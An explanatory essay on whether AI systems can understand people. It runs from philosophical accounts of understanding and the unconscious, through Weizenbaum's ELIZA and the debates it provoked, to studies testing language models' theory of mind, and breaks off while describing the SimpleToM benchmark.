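# Can an AI system understand a human being? The claim about the subconscious, and decisions about people

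## What "understanding a person" and "the subconscious" mean

Computer programs now estimate what people feel, what they want and what they will do next, and courts, companies and public agencies act on some of the estimates. People often object that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot understand a human being, because algorithms have no access to the subconscious. Some of them conclude that AI should never decide about people. The objection packs four claims together:

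1. Machines have no unconscious.
2. Machines cannot detect the unconscious of a human being.
3. Machines therefore cannot understand human beings.
4. Machines therefore should not decide about human beings.

"The unconscious" here means mental states and processes that affect a person but that the person cannot report. "Subconscious" is the everyday word for it.

Each claim could be true while the next one is false. Take a friend who keeps cancelling dinners. She has called off four of the last six, always on the afternoon itself and always with a headache. A calendar program surely has no unconscious, yet it could register that the headaches come only when a certain couple is on the guest list, a pattern that she has never noticed and would deny. That is at least a trace of something in her that she cannot report. (A thermometer has no fever either.)

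Suppose instead that no program can detect anything of the kind. Her reason may still be one that she knows well: she lost her job in March, the others always ask about work, and she has said so in a letter to her sister. Anyone who understands that letter has the explanation without knowing anything about her unconscious. Whether a program can understand a letter at all is disputed, most famously in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument.

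Even if programs understand nothing about her, a restaurant's software may still correctly determine whether she owes a deposit on a table she booked herself, provided the rule is that anyone who has cancelled twice pays one. The rule doesn't depend on her reasons for cancelling. Understanding her also doesn't give someone the right to make decisions about her. Her brother may understand her better than anyone, but no court would let him be the judge in her case.

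### Forecasting someone and making sense of someone

"Understand" covers at least two abilities. Predictive understanding is the ability to forecast what a person will do, say or feel. Interpretive understanding is the ability to grasp a person's reasons and how the situation looks to them, so that their actions make sense from their point of view. A host who has learned to set one fewer place when the couple is coming has some predictive understanding of the friend, but may have no idea why she stays away. Knowing about the lost job and the questions at the table would give the host interpretive understanding, but the host might still guess wrong every week, because someone with that reason to stay home might also make the effort to come.

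The idea that people require a distinct kind of understanding is about three centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces it from Giambattista Vico in the early eighteenth century to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood. This kind of understanding is often called *Verstehen*, the German word for "understanding". In the entry's reading of Dilthey, we understand an episode in someone's life when we see what part it plays in realising their basic values, their idea of what makes life worth living. Once the host sees that the friend has built her life around independence, the host understands why she finds a friendly question about work unbearable.

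The sociologist Max Weber brought *Verstehen* into social science and tied it to causes. In *Economy and Society* he distinguished seeing that a man is chopping wood from understanding why, which might be for a wage, for his own stove or to work off a rage. Weber treated even a convincing interpretation as a hypothesis until events bore it out. He also held that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar, meaning that an interpreter need not resemble the person interpreted.

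The British philosopher Peter Winch drew a sharper distinction. In the example discussed in the blog *philosophy of science for psychiatry* (2009), a researcher can find out what time most people vote and which social groups vote most. These statistics don't establish what makes a mark on a piece of paper a vote; for that, the researcher needs the rules that the voters themselves grasp. Similarly, the friend's record of four cancellations in six doesn't show whether a late cancellation counts as an insult or as nothing much, because that depends on the understandings among these particular friends.

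Philosophers disagree about how much of a person's inner view interpretation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical psychologist who has mapped, flawlessly and from the outside, how all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears fit together. Defenders of *Verstehen* maintain that this psychologist still lacks a sense of how the world looked to Lincoln. Positivists objected that people who try to take up another's perspective easily project their own concerns onto it, and that reliving an experience does not explain it, since many people cannot account for events they have lived through. Another critic, the German philosopher of interpretation Hans-Georg Gadamer, thought that nobody ever gets out of their own framework.

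The critical theorists' objection matters most for the claim about the subconscious. They argued that a person's own perspective often masks what drives their behaviour, including motives they do not acknowledge. If they are right, a host who takes up the friend's point of view will find a headache as the explanation, and an outsider with six months of guest lists may be better placed to find the underlying motive. Seeing things from a person's side and reaching what is hidden from that person are therefore different abilities. Anyone who complains that machines lack both should expect that improving one may do nothing for the other.

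Stephen Grimm, a philosopher at Fordham University, has asked whether understanding people is deeply different from understanding nature. We understand nature by appealing to causes, mechanisms and laws. In a lecture abstract printed in Bucknell Philosophy's *Stephen Grimm, Associate Professor of Philosophy at Fordham University* (2014), he asks whether understanding people requires an appeal to something else, "perhaps to notions like values or goods". Grimm thought that earlier attempts to mark the difference fell short. As Morales summarises his proposal in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, one must grasp how a person's states fit together and also take what the person is after to be good in some way. On this view, the host would have to see her independence as worth protecting.

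Morales criticises the proposal, and spiteful actions are one difficulty for it. If the friend cancels to punish the host for an old slight, the host can follow her reasoning exactly without finding anything good in it. A defender of Grimm could reply that the host must at least recognise a slight as the sort of thing that matters. That seems right, but recognising this is much weaker than taking her aim to be good.

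Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, sets a different requirement. She describes empathy as emotionally charged, imaginative perspective-taking, and argues that it is the only source of what she calls humane understanding, which means directly apprehending that another person's emotion is intelligible. A host might know that the friend feels ashamed, and know why, and still find the shame baffling in someone so capable. The host gains humane understanding by imagining being asked the question across the table, so that the shame seems a natural response. If Bailey is right, a system that feels nothing cannot have this understanding, however well it forecasts. That would be a serious argument that machines cannot understand people, or not fully, but it depends on their lack of emotions and does not involve the unconscious.

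### Knowing someone by dealing with them

Other philosophers think that no amount of understanding about a person amounts to knowing them. Benton's *Epistemology Personalized* starts from the fact that many languages have separate verbs for the two. Spanish has *saber* for knowing that something is so and *conocer* for knowing a person or a city, and German has *wissen* and *kennen*. His test case is Juan and Julia, who sit on the same large committee for years. They know each other's names, jobs and opinions, and have watched each other speak, but have never spoken to each other directly. Intuitively, they do not know each other. On Benton's account, they lack an encounter in which each addresses the other as "you", shares some of their own thoughts or feelings, and attends to the other's response.

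Some very well-informed people don't satisfy the condition, including stalkers and biographers of people long dead, even a biographer who has learned more facts about his subject than the subject knew himself. Pen pals and chat-room friends do satisfy it, because Benton does not require people to meet in person. He does hold that the relation is symmetric, so I know you personally only if you know me, which requires that we both have minds.

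Benton builds partly on the philosopher Bonnie Talbert, who asks what it takes to know someone *well*. Talbert says it takes shared experience and a skill in how to be with that particular person, developed over many interactions. In her view, "the other must consent to be known". The host gets this kind of knowledge by ringing the friend and asking. The friend may tell the truth, tell part of it, or change the subject. The host learns something in each case, and the friend partly decides what.

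Knowing a person also affects what it is reasonable to expect. Benton imagines two people with the same evidence about whether Tom will keep a promise. If the deadline passes and Tom has not done what he promised, the one who knows him personally may be justified in believing for a while longer that he will. By the same reasoning, a host who knows the friend may be justified in setting a place for her again despite a forecast that she will stay away. Benton's argument concerns what the host is entitled to believe, and it gives no reason to think that the host will be right more often than the calendar program.

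P. F. Strawson described a related difference in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. We normally take the participant attitude toward people we deal with, which means we resent them, forgive them, and feel grateful to them or hurt by them. We can also step back and take an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage or treat. A host who tells the friend that the cancellations hurt has taken the participant attitude, while one who quietly stops counting on her has taken the objective one. Some of the unease about machines making decisions about people may come from being treated with the objective attitude, and a person who minds being handled as a case will mind it just as much when the forecast behind the decision is accurate.

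The question of what it means to understand a person rests on an older one about how anyone knows another mind. Farkas (2023) discusses the widespread view that nobody observes other people's minds directly and that everyone infers them from what they see and hear. Eilan's *Knowing and understanding other minds* examines the rival approach, which tries to explain this knowledge through social interaction. On the inferential view, the host and the calendar program both make inferences, but from different evidence. On the interactive view, the host has a source of knowledge that a program watching from outside lacks. Whether a program that converses has this source depends on whether anything on its side can count as a partner.

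### Two ideas of the unconscious

Sigmund Freud's dynamic unconscious consists of wishes and memories that a person actively keeps out of awareness because they would be painful or shameful. They still affect the person through symptoms, dreams and slips. Freud disliked the word "subconscious", which his French contemporary Pierre Janet did much to popularize. Janet's patients also acted on ideas that they could not report, but he explained this by dissociation. He thought that a mind weakened by shock or illness failed to hold its contents together, and that some of them split off without being pushed out.

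The cognitive unconscious is ordinary mental processing that happens without awareness, not repressed material. The psychologist John Kihlstrom's influential 1987 review in *Science* drew on research into automatic skills, subliminal perception, hypnosis and memories that affect behaviour without being recalled. The psychologist George Miller gave the everyday example of recalling your mother's maiden name. The answer appears at once, but people who are asked how they came up with it have nothing to report.

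The friend's headaches could have either sort of source. Perhaps she envies the couple, finds the envy intolerable and hides it from herself, and the headache gets her out of the evening. Or perhaps a run of bad evenings has made her tense up when she hears their names, and she blames the tension on a long day. The evidence for processing without awareness is strong, but it does not support repressed envy, and whether hidden motives of that sort exist at all is contested. A system might also do well with one and badly with the other, so we can't judge the claim that algorithms cannot reach "the subconscious" until someone says which sense is meant.

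### What people can report about themselves

By definition, the friend has no access to her own unconscious, and she may also have poor access to the ordinary causes of her behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct introspective access to the higher mental processes behind their judgements and choices, and supported this with a series of small experiments.

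In the best known of these studies, the researchers posed as consumer surveyors in a commercial establishment and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices through the smell of the stockings. They could only guess at its cause, and suggested that shoppers may be in the habit of holding off on what they see first.

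In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but when asked why they had named Tide, they said that it was well known or that their mothers used it.

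Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by consulting a common-sense theory of what would plausibly cause it. The explanation is correct when the theory happens to fit, but even then it does not come from introspection. On this account, the friend who blames a long day would be using the same kind of theory that any onlooker could use.

The experiments do not quite support this strong conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence the subjects were no better than the subjects' reports. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the data did not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues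 in an experiment that suggest to participants what answer is wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) distinguishes a mental process from its causes. On that view, a shopper could correctly report how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had biased the comparison.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), in which Morris, Carlson and colleagues report five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main task, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, which varied on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices, extracted the weights that best explained them and compared these with the reports. The average correlation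 was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had used a single attribute, which made the task easier, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their whole method of choosing, which Morris and colleagues put at two to three times the chance rate. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all of their choices and were paid for accuracy, so they probably did not infer everything they knew from their own behaviour.

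The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. The house-hunters were shown the nine attributes and reported which ones they cared about, while the stocking-buyers faced an influence that nobody would think of as a reason. People seem to know a fair amount about the considerations they weigh and much less about influences that affect them without being weighed. Either way, humans as well as machines lack access to part of what moves a person. If that ruled out understanding, the host could not understand the friend, and the friend could not understand herself, unless humans have some indirect route to the unconscious that machines lack, as some psychoanalysts maintain.

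### Checking a guess about an inner state

Anyone who claims that a system can or cannot detect what someone feels needs a way to tell when the system is right. In psychology, a construct is the inner state or trait that a measure is meant to capture, such as anger or the friend's reluctance to come to dinner. A proxy is something observable that stands in for the construct, such as a scowl for anger or a late cancellation for reluctance. Ground truth is the answer used to score the system's guess.

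A guess about behaviour is easy to check, because the friend either comes on Thursday or does not. No comparable event shows whether she is reluctant. The people who build the system might ask her, have her friends rate her messages, or record her pulse when the invitation arrives, but each of these is another proxy. A program that agrees with her friends' ratings 90 per cent of the time has only been shown to reproduce those ratings, and it may have learned the friends' mistakes too.

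Proxies for the same state can also give conflicting results. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Some were given a weighty scientific reason for the repetition, while others were told that the experimenter was more or less just curious. Those given the weaker reason showed a smaller skin response to the shocks and learned faster, as if the shocks now hurt less, yet they did not report significantly less pain. If the construct is pain, the skin response suggests a reduction that the reports don't show. No instrument measures pain directly, so researchers need a theory of pain to decide which proxy to believe. Agreement among proxies that err in different ways would be better evidence than any one of them.

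Even Morris and colleagues, in their careful comparison, score one proxy, the self-report, against another, the weights that a model infers from choices. They tested their models by simulating decision-makers whose weights they had set themselves and confirming that the models recovered those weights. Human participants' true weights are unknown, so the models' estimates for them cannot be checked in the same way. Unconscious states are even harder to verify because the person's own report, the proxy that researchers usually fall back on, cannot confirm them.

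## ELIZA and Weizenbaum's case against delegating decisions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, one of the first programs to hold a conversation in typed English. ELIZA mostly rearranged the user's own words, as Weizenbaum said from the start. He described the program in print in 1966, and ten years later he argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers should never act as judges or psychotherapists. He meant this argument to apply even to machines far more capable than ELIZA, and very little of it depends on the unconscious.

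### How ELIZA produced its replies

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA's method in enough detail for other programmers to copy it. ELIZA scanned a typed sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary at the time held about 50 keywords. Each keyword had decomposition rules, which split a sentence into numbered parts, and reassembly rules, which built a reply from some of those parts.

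In "It seems that you hate me", for example, "you" is a keyword. One of its decomposition rules is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The rule splits the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) puts the third part into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The rules would treat any other verb the same way. Weizenbaum compared the procedure to the way a foreigner might respond after catching only a couple of words but wanting to seem interested.

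When a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA used the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the first keyword is "I", which would have produced "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind, so the program replied, "Who in particular are you thinking of". That reply drew on some knowledge of people, which Weizenbaum had supplied.

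His paper also prints a longer conversation, in which the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program reaches the comma before it has found a keyword, so it deletes "Well". It then finds the keyword "my", changes it to "your", and changes "me" to "you". A rule prints "your" and everything after it, which gives "Your boyfriend made you come here". The program also stores a version of this sentence for later. Several exchanges on, the user is talking about her father and types only "Bullies." This contains no keyword, so the program falls back on the stored sentence and asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The question reads like a therapist's insight that the boyfriend is a bully too.

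### How people responded

Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who left most of the talking to the client. This setting hid the program's ignorance. If a psychiatrist responds to "I went for a long boat ride" with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, and then also credits the other party with knowledge and insight. He added that the impression of being understood "even in real life may be illusory".

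Weizenbaum had been interested in such impressions for some years. *The Limits of Computation*, a recent paper on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes a 1962 article in which he wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed measuring the author's success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in a conversation, and never set out to invent the chatbot.

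Weizenbaum was still startled by how strongly people reacted. In the book he recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations with ELIZA overnight, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading understanding into a computer's output later became known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum's evidence is anecdotal and mostly concerns people around him at MIT, so it doesn't show how common the reaction was. It does show that a person can feel understood by a program that doesn't understand them.

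Some psychiatrists saw a use for such programs. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* recounts that Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist, thought automation might improve therapy, which was scarce in state psychiatric hospitals. In a 1966 paper, Colby, James Watt and John Gilbert suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, with human therapists helping to design and run it. They also described the human therapist as an information processor who follows decision rules. Weizenbaum asked what image therapists could have of their patients if they thought of themselves that way.

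### Why a computer's intelligence would be alien

The book argues in long, polemical chapters, but the part about understanding people reduces to four premises:

1. People know some things only because they have a human body.
2. They know other things only because other human beings have treated them as human beings.
3. Much of this knowledge never becomes explicit, and any description of it in symbols leaves out something essential for some human purposes.
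4. Some human problems call for this knowledge.

Weizenbaum concluded that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to those problems, because a computer acquires its knowledge through a different history, which he called its socialisation. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) repeats a sentence from the book saying that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain.

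Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* quotes Weizenbaum on the knowledge involved in a sympathetic touch. He called this knowledge partly "kinesthetic", meaning that part of it is the feel of moving and touching, and said that acquiring it "involves having a hand to say the very least". As an example of knowledge that stays unspoken, his book describes how he and his wife would stand over their sleeping children, each knowing what the other felt without speaking.

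The argument depends most on the third premise. The first two describe how people acquire certain knowledge, but a computer might acquire the same knowledge another way, for instance if somebody typed it in. Weizenbaum needed to explain why this would fail, and his reason was that the knowledge loses something when it is written down.

Most of what Weizenbaum had in mind is unconscious only in a mild sense. A father who knows how to calm a frightened child may be unable to say what he does, but he isn't hiding it from himself. His skill is closer to the cognitive unconscious than to Freud's repressed wishes. In one passage Weizenbaum goes further and writes that people understand things through more than their conscious faculties, and that they can listen "with the third ear". The psychoanalyst Theodor Reik had used that phrase as the title of a book about how analysts draw on their own unconscious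 responses to a patient. Weizenbaum thought computers could not simulate this kind of understanding, so he did hold something like the popular claim. But he asserted it more than he argued for it, and his four premises don't require it. They also don't imply that a program could not detect a repressed wish from the outside, as the calendar program might detect the pattern in a friend's headaches.

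### "Cannot" and "ought not"

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum called the question obscene. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks", he writes, because they would reach their answers on bases that no human being should be willing to accept.

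This objection still depends on the four premises, since a computer's basis for a judgement is unacceptable partly because its intelligence is alien. Two other objections do not. First, Weizenbaum feared that therapy by machine would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. He drew a comparison with surgeons, who have to distance themselves from a patient in order to cut, and who may after many years come to see everyone, including themselves, as a thing to cut and sew. Second, he wrote in 1972 that once nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis on which to challenge it.

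Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing is connected to responsibility. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, in which the facts and a rule determine the answer. Choosing takes judgement, and the person who chooses has to answer for the result. The restaurant's software can decide whether a customer who has cancelled twice owes a deposit. A manager who waives the deposit because the customer has just lost her job is choosing. The restaurant could add a hardship rule to the software, but someone would still have to choose the rule and what counts as hardship.

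People can also decide without choosing. Weizenbaum quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt on policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated". A clerk who adds up points on a form and sends out a refusal is also calculating. Weizenbaum's criticism therefore applies to some human procedures as well as automated ones, and putting a person at the end of the process doesn't guarantee that anyone has made a choice.

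### The replies of McCarthy and Buchanan

The quarrel over the book was heated. Ben Kuipers of MIT thought the book raised important concerns, but even he complained of "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). McCarthy's review was openly hostile, and a reader's letter, *Book-review complaint* (1977), objected that he should not have reviewed a book that attacked his own work.

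McCarthy's best argument appears in the exchange that followed the draft of his review. In McCarthy (1976), *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, he took Weizenbaum to hold that computers can't understand humans because their experience differs. His counterexample was people who are deaf, mute and blind but develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This shows that a mind can do without much ordinary experience. But these people have human bodies, and other people raise them. Helen Keller, the most famous of them, learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her palm. She lacked two senses, but she had both of the things that Weizenbaum's first two premises require, so the example doesn't refute him.

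They also disagreed about what it would mean for a machine to cure someone. Weizenbaum had compared therapy by machine to prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that severs connections in the brain and, in his words, "cures" certain disorders while doing terrible harm. McCarthy replied that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure people. By the same reasoning, damage to a patient's self-image would count against a computer therapist in any proper trial. McCarthy did not support any existing program and thought work on one was premature, but he asked why an attempt would be immoral if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for benefits and side effects.

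That is a fair challenge, because Weizenbaum offered no evidence that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and researchers could look for the effect. The question is no longer hypothetical, since developers now market chatbots for therapy. A trial would be less able to settle his wider worry, that the practice would change how a whole culture understands human beings, because patients in the control group live in that culture too.

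*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) sets out Weizenbaum's argument in three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, computers can never fully understand human problems, and it is therefore wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on programs that gave expert advice, doubted the first step because we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, for example when we vote.

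Weizenbaum could accept the example. In his answer to McCarthy, he allowed that we all have to take a clinical attitude towards people in many situations, provided that we don't lose sight of the whole person. But this gives him no rule for telling which decisions need more than the clinical attitude. He thought that therapy and judging did, and most people would agree about therapy. But courts also set fixed fines for parking, and few drivers want the judge to learn more about them. Buchanan also complained that Weizenbaum sometimes refused to give reasons and appealed to an inner voice instead. Buchanan observed that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so we don't necessarily feel safer knowing that he has consulted it.

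Buchanan's three steps leave out part of Weizenbaum's case. They make the moral conclusion depend on what computers fail to understand, but the objections about self-image and responsibility would remain even if a computer understood everything. On responsibility, Buchanan answers that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override them, and that a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Weizenbaum was close to this position. He later said that "incomprehensibility is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems", which implies that better design could meet some of his objection. It would not help a patient who feels handled as an object, because explaining the treatment clearly does not change it.

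### The premises and large language models

ELIZA had about 50 keywords, whereas large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its successors, learn statistical patterns from vast quantities of human writing. This change most affects Weizenbaum's third premise. He pictured knowledge entering a computer because somebody had put it into words. A language model can learn that "everybody" usually means someone in particular without being told, because in many written conversations people ask who. Writing also carries traces of bodies and childhoods that its authors never meant to explain. For example, a letter about a lost job may reveal a lot about shame without using the word.

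The record is still incomplete, because most of what passes between parents over a sleeping child is never written down. Someone forecasting what the parents will do next may need very little of what is missing, but it may be exactly what someone needs for what Bailey calls humane understanding, in which another person's emotion makes sense from the inside.

The first two premises hold up better, though they prove less than Weizenbaum wanted. He wrote that no organism without a human body can know certain things "in the same way as humans know them". This is almost certainly true, and it applies to a language model as much as to ELIZA. A language model also hasn't been brought up as a child. It learns from records of how people treat one another, which is different from having depended on somebody's kindness. But a male obstetrician doesn't know labour in the way his patients do, and he may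 still be the right person to decide about a caesarean. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which has to be assessed separately for each task.

Weizenbaum's concern about relationships also applies to programs more sophisticated than ELIZA. *The Limits of Computation* presents it as a concern about deception, in which a program's show of sympathy turns an encounter that could have changed both parties into an alienating one. Better replies make that show more convincing. But users may not feel alienated. Front Porch Republic cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, in which 31 per cent of American teenagers who regularly used AI companions found them at least as satisfying as talking to people. This finding doesn't refute Weizenbaum, who already knew that people enjoyed confiding in ELIZA, but it doesn't support his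 prediction that users would come to think of themselves as objects.

Language models have made responsibility harder to secure in one respect, because they can produce a fluent justification for almost any output. Buchanan asked for the reasoning that had led to the result, and a plausible justification may not describe that reasoning. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study also gave sensible reasons for preferring one of several identical pairs of stockings. A manager who reads a model's justification and signs has not yet made a choice in Weizenbaum's sense, even where the law requires a human signature.

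## Tests of how well language models infer what people think and feel

A manager who relies on a language model's account of a customer needs to know how well the model can work out what people believe, want or feel. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. They have tested it in children for more than forty years, and recently they have given the same tests to language models. The results are mostly relevant to the claim that machines cannot understand human beings. We learn little from them about the unconscious, because the characters in the tests could report their beliefs and feelings if asked.

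### The false-belief task

The standard test checks whether someone can recognize that another person holds a false belief. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. Most three-year-olds say the box, and children begin to answer correctly at about four.

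Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave models this task and a second one about misleading labels. In an example from his 2023 paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete a sentence in which Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something. GPT-4 wrote "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts. When the sentence had Sam opening the bag and looking inside, it wrote "popcorn" every time.

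A model could get this right by always repeating the label. To rule that out, Kosinski added three stories in which Sam's belief is true, because she looks inside first, the label is accurate, or a cousin tells her about the popcorn. He then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four stories. Each of the eight stories came with two prompts, one about the contents of the bag and one about Sam's belief. A model had to get all 16 right to solve a task. The 40 tasks were newly written so that models could not have memorised the answers.

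The older models solved none of them. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds had solved in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text, since human writing often describes people who believe different things.

### Small changes to the stories

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman soon replied to the first version of Kosinski's paper, which lacked the true-belief stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made small changes to the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. When he made Sam's bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a 95 per cent probability as what she believed was inside. The probability was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag with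 popcorn and written the false label herself.

GPT-3.5 also failed when Ullman changed the stories about moved objects. In the original, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Ullman asked where Mark would think the cat was, and GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99 per cent, although Mark had just taken the cat out of it.

Ullman thought such failures should count for more than an average score would suggest. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorised the small ones, not that it has almost learned to multiply. This is a good argument about GPT-3.5, but it assumes that anyone with a theory of mind would pass the altered stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tried the alterations on 757 people,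 who failed half of them.

Some of the failures may also have little to do with reasoning about minds. To see that John knows where the cat is, a model has to infer that people can see through glass. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models maintained their performance when the story spelled out such steps, for instance that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. This suggests a gap in common sense about objects. That gap would still make a model an unreliable judge of real situations, where nobody spells these steps out.

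Newer models do better, with odd exceptions. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Claude received full marks on five of the seven kinds of alteration and none on the other two, transparent containers and objects placed *on* a container instead of in it. GPT-5 received half marks for the transparent containers and none for the objects on top. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude labelled this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was now in plain sight.

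De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. Each kind of alteration had only two items, so the exact scores mean little. But the mistake looks much like GPT-3.5's, in that a familiar plot prompted the usual answer.

### Hints, irony and faux pas

False beliefs are a small part of what people work out about each other, so Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of tests to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with people. They recruited 1,907 participants across all their experiments. Hinting tasks test whether someone can tell what a speaker wants from an indirect remark. For example, someone standing near a closed window who hears a friend say "it's a bit hot in here" should realise that she wants it open. Irony tasks test whether someone can tell if a speaker means what they say. GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants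 on both, and the people and all three models were close to perfect on the false-belief tests.

GPT-4 did worse than people only on the test of faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone because they don't know something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, says they're horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear, instead of giving the expected answer, no.

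Strictly speaking, that is correct. But people treat the remark as evidence, since a friend would be unlikely to say such a thing about curtains she knew were new. To find out whether GPT-4 had missed this, the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time. Strachan and colleagues concluded that it could draw the inference but didn't commit to it, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to make things up.

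LLaMA2 had the opposite problem. It beat the human participants on faux pas, but the correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers wrote new stories to check whether the model was biased towards that answer. In one, Amanda goes to a school reunion and meets Michael, who was once an awkward boy who wrote poetry. She either says something rude about an awkward poet from her class, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. People and GPT-4 both judged it more likely that Amanda had recognised him when she asked about poetry than when she asked about the bar. LLaMA2 didn't distinguish between the two, so its high score had come at least partly from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

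Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in a letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, which recommends the caution that animal behaviour researchers have learned to use. These researchers try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with a theory of mind, and they rely on evidence from many kinds of test. LLaMA2's faux pas score shows why a single test is not enough.

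### Predicting what someone will do

Identifying what someone believes is useful mostly because it helps predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests belief identification and behaviour prediction separately, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions. Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable?

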